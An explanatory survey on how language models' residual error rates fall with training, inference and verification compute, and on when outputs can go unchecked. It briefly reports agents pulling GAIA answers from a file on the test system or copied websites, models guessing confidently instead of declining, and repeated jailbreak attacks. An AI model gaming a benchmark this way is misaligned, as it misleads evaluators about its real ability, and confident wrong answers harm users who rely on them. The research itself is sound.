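# How language models' remaining error rates change with compute, and which tasks can run without human checking

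## What residual errors are and how they could change with compute

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text, such as answers, summaries, computer code or instructions to other software. The strongest models now get most answers right on many of the tasks people give them. The residual error rate is the share of outputs that are still wrong after training, reasoning and checking. Whether a system can work without people checking its outputs depends largely on that rate and on whether more computing power keeps reducing it.

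Tail errors are the rare failures that remain once a system is nearly always right. They matter at high volume because a system that handles a million tasks a day with 99% accuracy makes 10,000 errors a day. Engineers count reliability in nines: three nines means 99.9% correct, and five nines means 99.999%. At a million tasks, three nines leaves 1,000 errors and five nines leaves 10. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to argue that near-perfect test scores can hide large differences. Each further nine divides the errors by ten, so the step from 99.99% to 99.999% cuts errors by the same factor as the step from 90% to 99%, although it would be invisible on an ordinary accuracy chart.

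Some older industries require failure rates in this range. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite the industrial safety standard SIL 4, which requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000, and the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The comparison with language models is loose, because those figures count dangerous failures and most wrong outputs are harmless. Still, they give an idea of how far "nearly always right" can be from what a demanding user wants.

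### Success on repeated runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k suits programming, where an automatic test can identify an attempt that works. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of agents (models that act through software tools over several steps), introduced pass^k for work like customer service, where every customer expects the right result.

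Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of runs and the runs are independent. The chance that all eight of eight runs succeed (pass^8) is 0.9^8, or about 43%. The chance that at least one succeeds (pass@8) is 99.999999%, but achieving that reliability in practice requires something that can recognise a successful run.

That result depends heavily on the runs being independent. A model that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the other 10% would also have 90% accuracy on a single run, but its pass^8 and pass@8 would both be 90%, because repeating a task would never change the outcome. Rabanser and colleagues score this consistency separately from accuracy. For a task with success rate p, their outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails and 0 if it passes half the time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) similarly separates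 tasks that an agent solves on every run from those it solves only on some.

Real systems fall between the two extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) quotes a τ-bench result in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, succeeded at 61% of retail tasks on one try and 25% on all eight tries. If every task had the same 61% chance of success on each try, the model would have succeeded on all eight only about 2% of the time, so its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. Recent models show a similar mixture. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded on all three attempts at 31% of the 48 tasks in one group, and on at least one attempt at 54%. It failed all 54 attempts at the 18 tasks in another group.

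### Random and systematic error

A random error varies from run to run, so repeated attempts can outvote it. A systematic error is one that a model makes on most or all attempts at the same input. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the distinction into a formula that statisticians have long used for other purposes:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of single runs around that average. The researchers drew 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging more answers reduced variance in proportion to 1/E, where E is the size of the group, but did not change bias.

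*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) derives simple approximations for the systematic and random parts of the error rate on multiple-choice questions. Let g be the share of runs that give the correct answer and m the share that give the model's most common answer. The error rate is 1 − g and, leaving out a constant factor, its systematic part is m − g and its random part is 1 − m. If eight of nine runs are right, the error rate is 1/9, all of it random, because the most common answer is correct. If eight of nine runs give the same wrong answer and the other is right, the error rate is 8/9, of which 7/9 is systematic. A majority vote would remove the error in the first case but give the wrong answer almost every time in the second.

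Hägele and colleagues tracked the random part of error as a fraction of all error, and found that on the hardest questions this fraction tended to rise with model size, though the trend was noisy. Graham and colleagues object to this measure because it climbs as accuracy improves, even if the model's answers vary less. For example, it equals 1 for a model that is right eight times out of nine and 0.125 for a model that is wrong eight times out of nine. They reanalyzed the same data, measuring how often a model gets wrong a question that it usually gets right. That rate was lower for the largest model than for the smallest in all three model families. Their objection seems right where reliability is concerned, because users care about how many random errors there are, and these can become rarer even while making up a growing share of the remaining errors.

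The best direct evidence on whether scattered or recurring errors dominate in the tail comes from Kim and colleagues. They took templates of school maths problems, generated about 100,000 variants of each by changing the names and numbers, and ran three small models on them. In the cases they highlight, a single input value accounted for between 81% and 86% of a model's errors. One problem has a juggler with 168 balls, half of them golf balls, and asks how many of the golf balls are blue if 2/7 of them are. The model gpt-oss-20b correctly found that there were 84 golf balls but calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24, and it failed repeatedly when that fraction appeared. Majority voting concentrated the errors further because it removed the scattered mistakes and kept the recurring ones. These were small models on simple arithmetic, so the result does not settle what the tails of the largest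 models look like, but it does make it unsafe to assume that the last errors are random.

### Where compute can go

Computing power, or compute, can be used to train a model, produce answers or check them. More training compute allows more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) or more training text. Inference compute is used to produce answers, and more of it allows longer reasoning or repeated attempts. Checking requires a verifier, which is anything that accepts or rejects an output, such as a software test, a proof checker, another model or a person. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, groups answering and checking together as "test-time compute".

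More attempts by the same model mainly reduce random errors, while a verifier with its own source of information can also catch systematic ones. For example, a test that runs a program can reveal an error that the model repeats across attempts. Verifiers also accept some wrong outputs, and the share of wrong outputs they accept is called the false-accept rate.

### Three candidate curves

Write E for the residual error rate and C for the amount of compute of one kind. The simplest candidate is a power law:

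E = A·C^(−a)

Here A sets the starting level and a sets how steeply errors fall. Errors never stop falling on this curve, but each extra nine of reliability, which divides E by ten, requires multiplying C by 10^(1/a). That factor is 100 at a = 0.5 and about 2,150 at a = 0.3. Two extra nines, which divide E by 100, require factors of 10,000 and about 4.6 million, respectively.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compares accuracy on twelve benchmarks with training compute, using 130 training experiments run at Apple on models of up to 17 billion parameters. It fits the formula −log Q = A/C^a, where Q is accuracy. When Q is close to 1, −log Q is almost the same as the error rate 1 − Q, so the formula is approximately the power law above. The fitted coefficients imply values of a from about 0.13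 on WebQS, a set of factual questions, to about 0.37 on GSM8K, a school maths benchmark. If these exponents hold, cutting the error rate tenfold would require roughly 500 times the training compute on GSM8K and around 50 million times on WebQS.

Those are not reliable forecasts. Most of the models were far below 99% accuracy, and the exponents may change with the training method and the data. When the researchers predicted the accuracy of larger models from smaller ones, they missed by about two percentage points on average. That is a small miss for a model that scores 70%, but it is twenty times the total error rate of a system that is 99.9% accurate.

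The next candidate adds an error floor, a level below which the error rate does not fall however much of one resource goes in:

E = E0 + A·C^(−a)

If the target error rate is below the floor E0, no amount of compute reaches it. A target just above the floor also takes a lot of compute. With a floor of 0.09% and a target of 0.1%, the part of the error that shrinks with compute has to fall to 0.01%, so reaching 99.9% accuracy takes as much compute as reaching 99.99% would without a floor.

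Error rates can have a floor because of flaws in the test, such as ambiguous questions or wrong answer labels. Krajewski and colleagues allowed for this by fitting a maximum accuracy that could be below 100%. The fitted maximum was 100% on seven of the twelve benchmarks and 90.3%, 91.2% and 94.7% on three others. They considered the values for the remaining two unlikely to be correct. A floor can also come from the task, when the input does not contain enough information to determine the answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a proof that more parameters and training data do not lower this kind of floor, while extra context can lower part of it.

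Models still get some questions wrong at the highest levels of compute tried so far. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) studied models that read both images and text, and identified a class of questions that it calls ceiling-bound. At the highest levels of compute tested, accuracy was still below 20% in 85% of the 5,392 cases in this class, and reached 50% in only 7%. These results don't show whether models would still get the questions wrong at a thousand times the compute.

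The most hopeful candidate is exponential decline in the number of independent checks. If a share E1 of outputs is wrong before checking, and each of n checks lets through a fraction f of the wrong outputs that reach it, then

E = E1·f^n

Here each additional nine of reliability takes a fixed number of additional checks. If each check misses a tenth of the remaining errors (f = 0.1), one check adds one nine. With a poor checker that misses half of them (f = 0.5), adding three nines takes ten checks. Under a power law with a = 0.3, adding three nines would take ten billion times the compute.

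This exponential decline depends on the checks being independent. *From Approximation to Emergence* derives a similar formula for repeated attempts: if each attempt succeeds with probability p and a perfect judge picks the winner, the chance of failure after K attempts is (1 − p)^K. It adds that real attempts are correlated and real verifiers imperfect, so the failure rate often falls more slowly, and that more attempts do not help if they all make the same mistake. Likewise, if every available checker misses the same 2% of the original errors, the error rate falls quickly towards 2% of its starting value and stays there.

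### Why the beginnings look alike

The three curves are hard to tell apart early on, but they end at very different error rates. The table gives an invented example where each system starts with a 10% error rate. The power laws have a = 0.5, the floor is 0.5%, and each added unit of checking leaves 75% of the remaining errors.

| Units of compute | Power law | Power law with floor | Exponential decline |
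|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.5% | practically zero |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.6% | practically zero |

The curves differ by less than half a percentage point up to three units. A test with 1,000 questions could not distinguish them, because its standard error is about 0.8 points at these error rates. The exponential curve can be distinguished from the two power laws by ten units. The power laws are only half a point apart even at 100 units, although one will reach 99.9% accuracy and the other will not.

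Averaging over tasks also changes how the failure rate falls as attempts increase. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated attempts by a family of small models at 128 competition maths problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts, but the average over all the problems fell as a power law. This is because, after many attempts, the average depends mostly on a few problems that the models have a tiny chance of solving on any one attempt.

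For example, if the chance of success on one attempt is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). It takes 9 attempts to reach 90% average success, 99 to reach 99% and 999 to reach 99.9%. Each additional nine takes about ten times as many attempts, even though the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with more attempts. If some problems have no chance of success, the average failure rate can't fall below their share of the total. The curve for a whole benchmark therefore depends heavily on its mix of hard cases, and the same model could have a different curve on a different mix of tasks.

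Fitting a formula to the data does not solve the problem. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) compared the power law with a floor against a rival form on held-out data and found practically equal median relative errors of 2.60% and 2.57%. The paper also shows that the fitted floor and the fitted shape of the curve are not independent, and concludes that a fitted floor is not a measurement of the real one. Finding the real floor requires either data from close to it or some understanding of what causes the last errors.

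### What "without human checking" means

Unsupervised deployment means that no person checks an output before it takes effect. In practice this is a matter of degree, since people can check every output, a random sample, only the outputs that set off an alarm, or none.

In the earlier example of a million tasks a day with a 1% error rate, checking everything takes a million checks, and people still miss some errors. If people instead check a random 5% and never miss an error, they do 50,000 checks and catch about 500 of the 10,000 errors. Random sampling therefore removes few errors and is mainly useful for estimating the error rate. If an alarm flags 10% of the outputs and those contain 90% of the errors, people who catch every flagged error do 100,000 checks, and 1,000 errors get through. This raises accuracy from 99% to 99.9% with a tenth of the labour of checking everything. The best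 arrangement depends on how much harm an error does compared with the labour of a check.

The last arrangement depends on whether the alarm flags errors. Rabanser and colleagues measure whether an agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures, which users need to know to decide whether to "act, verify, or defer". Random errors are easier to flag because a second run will often disagree with the first. Comparing runs doesn't reveal an error when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

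## Theory: when errors must stop falling

A fitted curve can't show on its own whether errors have a floor, so theorists have tried to derive floors from the causes of error. Some errors happen because the input leaves out something the answer depends on, and others because a fact appears too rarely in the training data. Theorists have also explained why repeated attempts can reduce errors slowly even when no task is impossible. All of these results rest on assumptions, and a system that doesn't satisfy them can sometimes avoid the limits.

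### Missing information

Developers train language models to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They measure progress by the loss, which is the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used formula for how the loss falls during training, is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, but the irreducible term E stays. If only the model grows, the data term B/D^β stays too, so a loss that has leveled off with model size may still fall with more data.

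The irreducible term is the uncertainty about the output Y that remains once the input X is known, written H(Y|X). The loss is exactly the sum of this uncertainty and the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones, so a perfect predictor, which has no gap, still has a loss of H(Y|X). This result needs no assumptions about how the model works, but it doesn't determine how fast the loss falls. Subhabrata Majumdar's *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* cites estimates of 0.348 for α and 0.366 for β. With those exponents, cutting both shrinking terms tenfold takes about 750 times the parameters and 540 times the text. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times text, so it would rise about 400,000-fold.

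An irreducible loss does not imply an irreducible error rate. Programmers can write the same function with many different variable names, so the next token is uncertain even if every version works. The limit on reliability depends on how much uncertainty remains about which outputs are right.

Majumdar defines the reliability ceiling of a task as the share of the uncertainty about the output that the input resolves:

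R* = 1 − H(Y|X)/H(Y)

Suppose an office assistant has to choose one of eight equally common forms for each customer. Identifying the right form takes three bits. If the customer's message narrows the choice to two equally likely forms, it supplies two of the three bits, so R* is 2/3. Even the best possible assistant would still pick the wrong form half the time, so R* is not the same as accuracy.

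The proof uses a standard theorem called the data processing inequality, which states that processing a message cannot increase the information it carries about something else. A model's output depends only on its input and on random choices unrelated to the right answer, so the output can't carry more information about the right answer than the input did. This holds for a model of any size or design.

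For yes/no questions where both answers are equally common, Fano's inequality converts the ceiling into a minimum error rate. Accuracy of 99.9% requires R* to be at least 98.9%, and accuracy of 99.999% requires at least 99.98%, so even a little missing information can rule out very high reliability.

The remaining gap, 1 − R*, has two parts. The resolvable part comes from information that exists but is not in the input. If the customer's account record shows which form is right, looking it up closes the whole gap. The subjective part comes from questions that have no settled answer, such as which of two endings makes a better story. Majumdar proves that extra context can close at most the resolvable part. He sorts tasks accordingly:

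| Kind of task | What limits it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully verifiable | Nothing: the input determines the answer | Arithmetic, formal proofs, code with a complete specification |
| Ideally verifiable | Context missing from the input | Factual questions, medical diagnosis, code with an ambiguous specification |
| Unverifiable | Ambiguity that no context resolves | Creative writing, open-ended advice |

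The last row needs care, because ambiguity causes errors only if someone insists on one particular output. A reader who would be happy with any of a thousand poems has no reason to call 999 of them wrong. Majumdar allows for this by counting an output as acceptable if it is close enough to the target, and derives a lower bound on the failure rate:

failure rate ≥ (H(Y) − log 2M)/(L log V) − R*

Here M is the largest number of possible targets that one output can be close enough to, L is the length of the output in tokens and V is the size of the vocabulary. The bound is weak for the tasks that people most want to automate. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the denominator is 16.6 bits per token. If the target text carries three bits per token, the bound is above zero only when R* is below about 0.18. Majumdar acknowledges that the bound is trivial for tasks where the answer is nearly determined.

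He also looked for these ceilings in benchmark results, treating closely bunched top-five scores as a sign that progress had stalled. Maths benchmarks with exact checking and bunched scores had near-perfect top scores. On most writing benchmarks and some ambiguous question-answering benchmarks, scores bunched well below the maximum. This fits the theory, but leading models have similar designs and training data, so their scores could bunch together without being near a ceiling.

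### Facts seen only once

Information can also be missing from the training data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) analyses hallucinations (plausible but false statements) in a deliberately favourable setting. All the training documents are true, and each contains at most one fact. The facts are arbitrary, like what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, so no rule can predict the missing ones. The model is calibrated, meaning that statements it produces with a given probability occur about that often, on average, in real text.

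Suppose 20% of new documents would state facts absent from the training data. A calibrated model then gives about 20% of its probability to statements absent from that data. Far more of these statements are false than true, and the model cannot distinguish them, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates them from the share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once. Each of those facts would have been missing if the collectors had overlooked a single document, so their share indicates how many other facts the collectors did overlook. If 20% of birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

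Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to errors of all kinds. They compared generating statements with a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Their main inequality is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term err is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, and err_iiv is the error rate on an "is it valid?" test. Half of the test's statements come from real, error-free text, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. |V| is the number of plausible statements that are valid, |E| is the number that are erroneous, and δ measures miscalibration.

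The proof turns the model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model would generate it with probability above 1/|E|. Each false statement the classifier accepts adds 1/(2|E|) to the test error, because that is its share of the test. It adds at least twice as much to the generation error, because the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|.

The classifier can also reject true statements. Suppose the ones it rejects make up 20% of real text, and so 10% of the test. A calibrated model then gives about 20% of its probability to statements below the threshold. The true statements among them have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the 20% goes to errors. With birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. The generation error is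 then at least about 19.5%, less any miscalibration.

The bound is much less informative about rare errors. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least the share of facts seen once, minus δ and two other corrections. These are 2 divided by the number of wrong answers per question, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For birthdays and a billion examples, the two add up to about one percentage point. The theorem can explain a 20% error rate on obscure facts, but it does not give a lower limit for a system already 99.9% accurate.

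More training data can also lower the bound. Suppose the r-th most common fact has a probability proportional to r^(−1.5). The share of new documents with unseen facts then falls as a power law with no floor, roughly as n^(−1/3) for n training documents. Making that share ten times smaller therefore takes a thousand times as many documents.

In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) ask whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability a model assigns to statements outside its training data, and prove that any innovation leads to hallucination with high probability. More training data does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements. The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, given the training data. This assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for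 arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule and apply it to sums it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala say there is no statistical reason for errors on such systematic facts, or on facts that appear many times.

Some errors persist because a model cannot represent the right answer. Trigram models, an old kind of language model, choose each word from the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", a trigram model uses only "out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". Kalai and colleagues prove that if the two prompts are equally common and those are the only possible answers, the model must be wrong at least half the time. More training text would not change this limit, but the limit does not apply to a model that reads the whole sentence.

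Longer reasoning can have a similar effect. When asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Models read text as tokens instead of letters, which makes counting letters hard in a single step. The error looked systematic across repeated attempts, but working through the letters removed it.

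Another group of proofs is meant to show that hallucination is inevitable because of the limits of computation. They use a diagonal argument, which goes through all possible models and defines a task whose right answer differs from each model's answer on at least one input, so every model makes an error somewhere. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) replies that one error among infinitely many inputs does not show how often errors happen. It proves that good enough data and a suitable algorithm can make their probability negligible. The paper is right to focus on how often errors happen, which is what matters for reliability, but it does not show that anyone could collect enough data in practice.

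### Models that may decline to answer

Despite the bounds on hallucination, a model can avoid hallucinating if it outputs "I don't know" whenever it lacks an answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". The inequality still holds for this program, but the program is badly calibrated as a predictor of text, so δ is large and the lower bound allows an error rate of zero. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been trained to predict text but have not had the later training that shapes how they answer.

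OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable, but that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. Abstaining leaves the task undone, however, so an unsupervised deployment with a low rate of wrong outputs may still produce a steady flow of unanswered cases that someone or something has to handle.

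Models also have little reason to abstain if developers choose them by accuracy. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore beats an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a probability p of being right, the expected score is

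p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 9 points at a threshold of 90%. For three nines it would be 999 points, so a single wrong answer would cancel out 999 right ones.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple abstention method on four leading models from 2025. Each model answered 4,326 short factual questions twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The published scores imply that Google's Gemini 3 Pro went from 28% wrong answers to 9%, while its right answers fell from 71% to 61%. OpenAI's GPT-5 went from 44% wrong to 14%, and from 49% right to 42%. With this method, all four models gave far fewer wrong answers but scored lower on accuracy.

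Even so, about one in eight of the answers Gemini 3 Pro still gave were wrong. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also notes, comparing answers misses errors that a model repeats. The theory shows that abstention can remove the floor on false answers, but only if a model can identify which of its answers are wrong.

### Why exponentials add up to a power law

The limits so far concern what a model can know, but errors can also fall very slowly over repeated attempts even if the model can solve every problem. As the previous section described, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average across problems falls as a power law. They also proved when this happens.

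Averaged over problems with different success rates p, the failure rate (1 − p)^k becomes

F(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

where f(p) describes how success rates vary across problems. After k attempts, most problems with p well above 1/k are solved and most of those with p well below 1/k are not. The average failure rate is therefore close to the share of problems with success rates below 1/k. If f(p) is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, that share is proportional to k^(−b), which is a power law. The researchers prove that the connection runs in both directions under mild conditions, so a lasting power law implies a distribution of this shape near zero.

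Suppose, for example, that the success rates follow a Beta(0.3, 1) distribution, whose density is 0.3·p^(−0.7). The share of problems with a success rate below p is p^0.3, so about 25% of problems have a success rate below 1%, and about 6% have one below 1 in 10,000. For large k, the average failure rate is close to 0.897·k^(−0.3). The table compares this mixture with a set of problems that each have a 23% success rate on one attempt, the same as the mixture's average.

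| Attempts | Failure if all problems are equally hard | Failure with Beta(0.3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 10 | 7% | 44% |
| 100 | 4 in a trillion | 22% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 1.4% |

With the mixture, reaching 99% success takes about 3.2 million attempts and reaching 99.9% takes about 7 billion. These figures assume a perfect verifier.

Without the nearly hopeless problems, the power law disappears. If every problem had a success rate of at least 1%, the average failure rate would be at most 0.99^k, and each extra nine would take at most 229 more attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues saw something similar in data on jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules), which covered repeated attacks on several models using 159 harmful prompts. For most of the models, the attacks' failure rate fell as a power law. For Llama 3 8B,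 a small Meta model, it fell faster than any power law, because every prompt worked within the permitted number of attempts and none was nearly hopeless.

Problems with no chance of success add a floor to the error rate, so repeated attempts can produce all three curves from the previous section, depending on the success rates near zero. These rates are also the hardest to measure. After a thousand failures in a row, we can't tell a success rate of 1 in 100,000 from zero. Because a real benchmark has a finite number of problems, a power law can't continue forever. With enough attempts, the curve must fall exponentially or flatten out.

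A floor can also vanish when models get more attempts at each problem. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested Pythia, a family of small research models, on 128 school maths problems, with training compute varying by a factor of about 100,000. They fitted a power law with a floor to −log of the success rate. With one attempt per problem, the fitted floor was about 2, which corresponds to a maximum success rate of about 14% however much training compute is added. With 100 attempts, it was practically zero. The single-attempt floor applies to the Pythia models rather than to language models in general, since the strongest models now solve nearly all problems of this kind in one attempt.

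### Why randomised algorithms do better

Computer scientists have long known how to make an unreliable procedure reliable with little extra computation. The Miller–Rabin test, for example, uses random numbers to check whether a number is prime. Any composite (non-prime) number has at most a 1/4 chance of passing one round as prime, and less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing ten independent rounds.

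The same approach works when an algorithm's errors are harder to recognise. Suppose an algorithm gives the right answer at least two thirds of the time on every input. If we run it k times and take the majority answer, the chance of error is at most e^(−k/18), by a standard bound. Each further nine of reliability therefore takes the same number of extra runs, about 41. In the Beta(0.3, 1) example, each nine took about 2,150 times as many attempts as the one before.

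A randomised algorithm makes its own random choices, and its guarantee holds on every input, including the hardest. A language model that is right 90% of the time on average may still be wrong most of the time on some inputs. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on 98% of inputs but only 40% of the time on the other 2%, where its wrong answers are always the same. Its error rate on one attempt is 11%. Voting over many attempts removes nearly all the errors on the first group but makes the model almost always wrong on the second, so the error rate settles at 2%.

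For a few mathematical problems, a program can compute the answer for a hard input from its answers for random inputs. If a function satisfies f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r), as a linear function does, the program can compute f(x) from the values at x + r and r. When r is random and arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, x + r and r are each uniformly random, so a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs has at most a 2% chance of error for any x. Voting over different values of r reduces that chance exponentially in the number of votes. Most requests to a language model have no such structure. Rewording a question may change the answer, but nothing guarantees that errors on different wordings are independent.

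### Where current systems stand

Theory can show that a limit exists under stated conditions, but the quantities needed to tell how close a current system is to that limit are hard to measure. Majumdar notes that the reliability ceiling can't be observed directly and that estimating it from limited data is an open problem. The hallucination bound depends on how many training facts appear only once, which outsiders can't count without the training data. The bound also assumes that the model is calibrated, and later stages of training often weaken calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model that does not hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in their sense.

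An error rate that levels off in practice could therefore have any of these causes, or none of them. Changing the system can help distinguish them. If errors fall when the model gets access to the customer's records, information was missing from the input. If they fall when the model works through the problem in smaller steps, the limit came from how it was answering. If neither change helps, the task may be ambiguous, or the model may lack an ability that a later model will have.

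## Comparisons across model sizes and generations

Larger and newer models make fewer errors on most tests, but their remaining errors are not necessarily easier to guard against. A model can improve on hard questions while still failing some easy ones, or guess where an older model would have declined to answer.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions, and rated each question by how hard people would expect it to be. Larger models, and those with further training to follow instructions, got more answers right. They also avoided far fewer questions, often giving a plausible wrong answer instead. Even the best models failed some easy questions, so users could not safely skip checking at any level of difficulty.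 The newest model tested was GPT-4, from 2023, so the study's results are now mainly of historical interest.

### Guessing and declining

More recent models differ widely in how often they guess. The firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, out of all those it did not answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

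These figures are not the share of all answers that are wrong. If A is the share of questions a model answers correctly and h is its hallucination rate, the share it answers wrongly is

W = (1 − A)·h

A model that answers more questions correctly can therefore have a higher hallucination rate and still give fewer wrong answers. In the results from Kalai and colleagues in the previous section, for example, Gemini 3 Pro got 71% of questions right and 28% wrong, and GPT-5 got 49% right and 44% wrong. By the definition above, Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate was 28/29, or about 97%, and GPT-5's was 44/51, or about 86%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was higher because it almost never declined to answer.

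The rate can also change greatly without any change to the model. The two-answer abstention method from the previous section cut Gemini 3 Pro's rate from 97% to about 23% and GPT-5's from 86% to about 24%. This suggests that the large differences between the leading models of late 2026 come at least as much from how developers trained them to handle doubt as from the amount of compute the developers used.

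A low rate is still valuable when nobody checks the answers. If Gemini 4 Argon answered only half the questions on a test correctly, a 4% rate would mean it gave wrong answers to 2% of all the questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, with a 59% rate, would have to answer about 96.6% of the questions correctly to give as few wrong answers.

### Twelve measures of agent reliability

Agents act as well as answer questions, so they can fail in more ways. Rabanser and colleagues define twelve measures of agent reliability, in four groups drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

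| Group | Measure | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | How similar the frequencies of different actions are across runs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | How similar the sequences of actions are across runs |
| Consistency | Resources | How steady cost, time and other resource use are across runs |
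| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools sometimes fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | The chance that a random success has higher stated confidence than a random failure |
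| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks with no rule violation |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity on tasks with a violation |

The overall reliability score averages the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, where predictability is measured by the Brier score alone. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

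They tested agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. For τ-bench, the simulated customer service test, they used 26 airline tasks after dropping 24 that had errors in the task or answer key. Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the format of the data tools returned. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

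The preprint covers 14 models released over 18 months, and the conference version covers 15 released over 24 months. The 15 include GPT-5.2 twice because it ran at two reasoning settings. The newest are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all older than the models in Artificial Analysis's fall tests.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, explains two other changes. The preprint's formula for outcome consistency gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed. A task with four successes out of five now scores 0.36, so the same results can produce higher consistency scores than before. The team also found that agents could sometimes get GAIA's answers from a file on the test system or from websites that had copied the benchmark, and blocked access to both.

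These changes did not alter the main finding that accuracy rose quickly while overall reliability rose slowly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The table below groups the dashboard's 15 agents by accuracy and averages the scores in each group.

| Accuracy | Agents | Average accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination |
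|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
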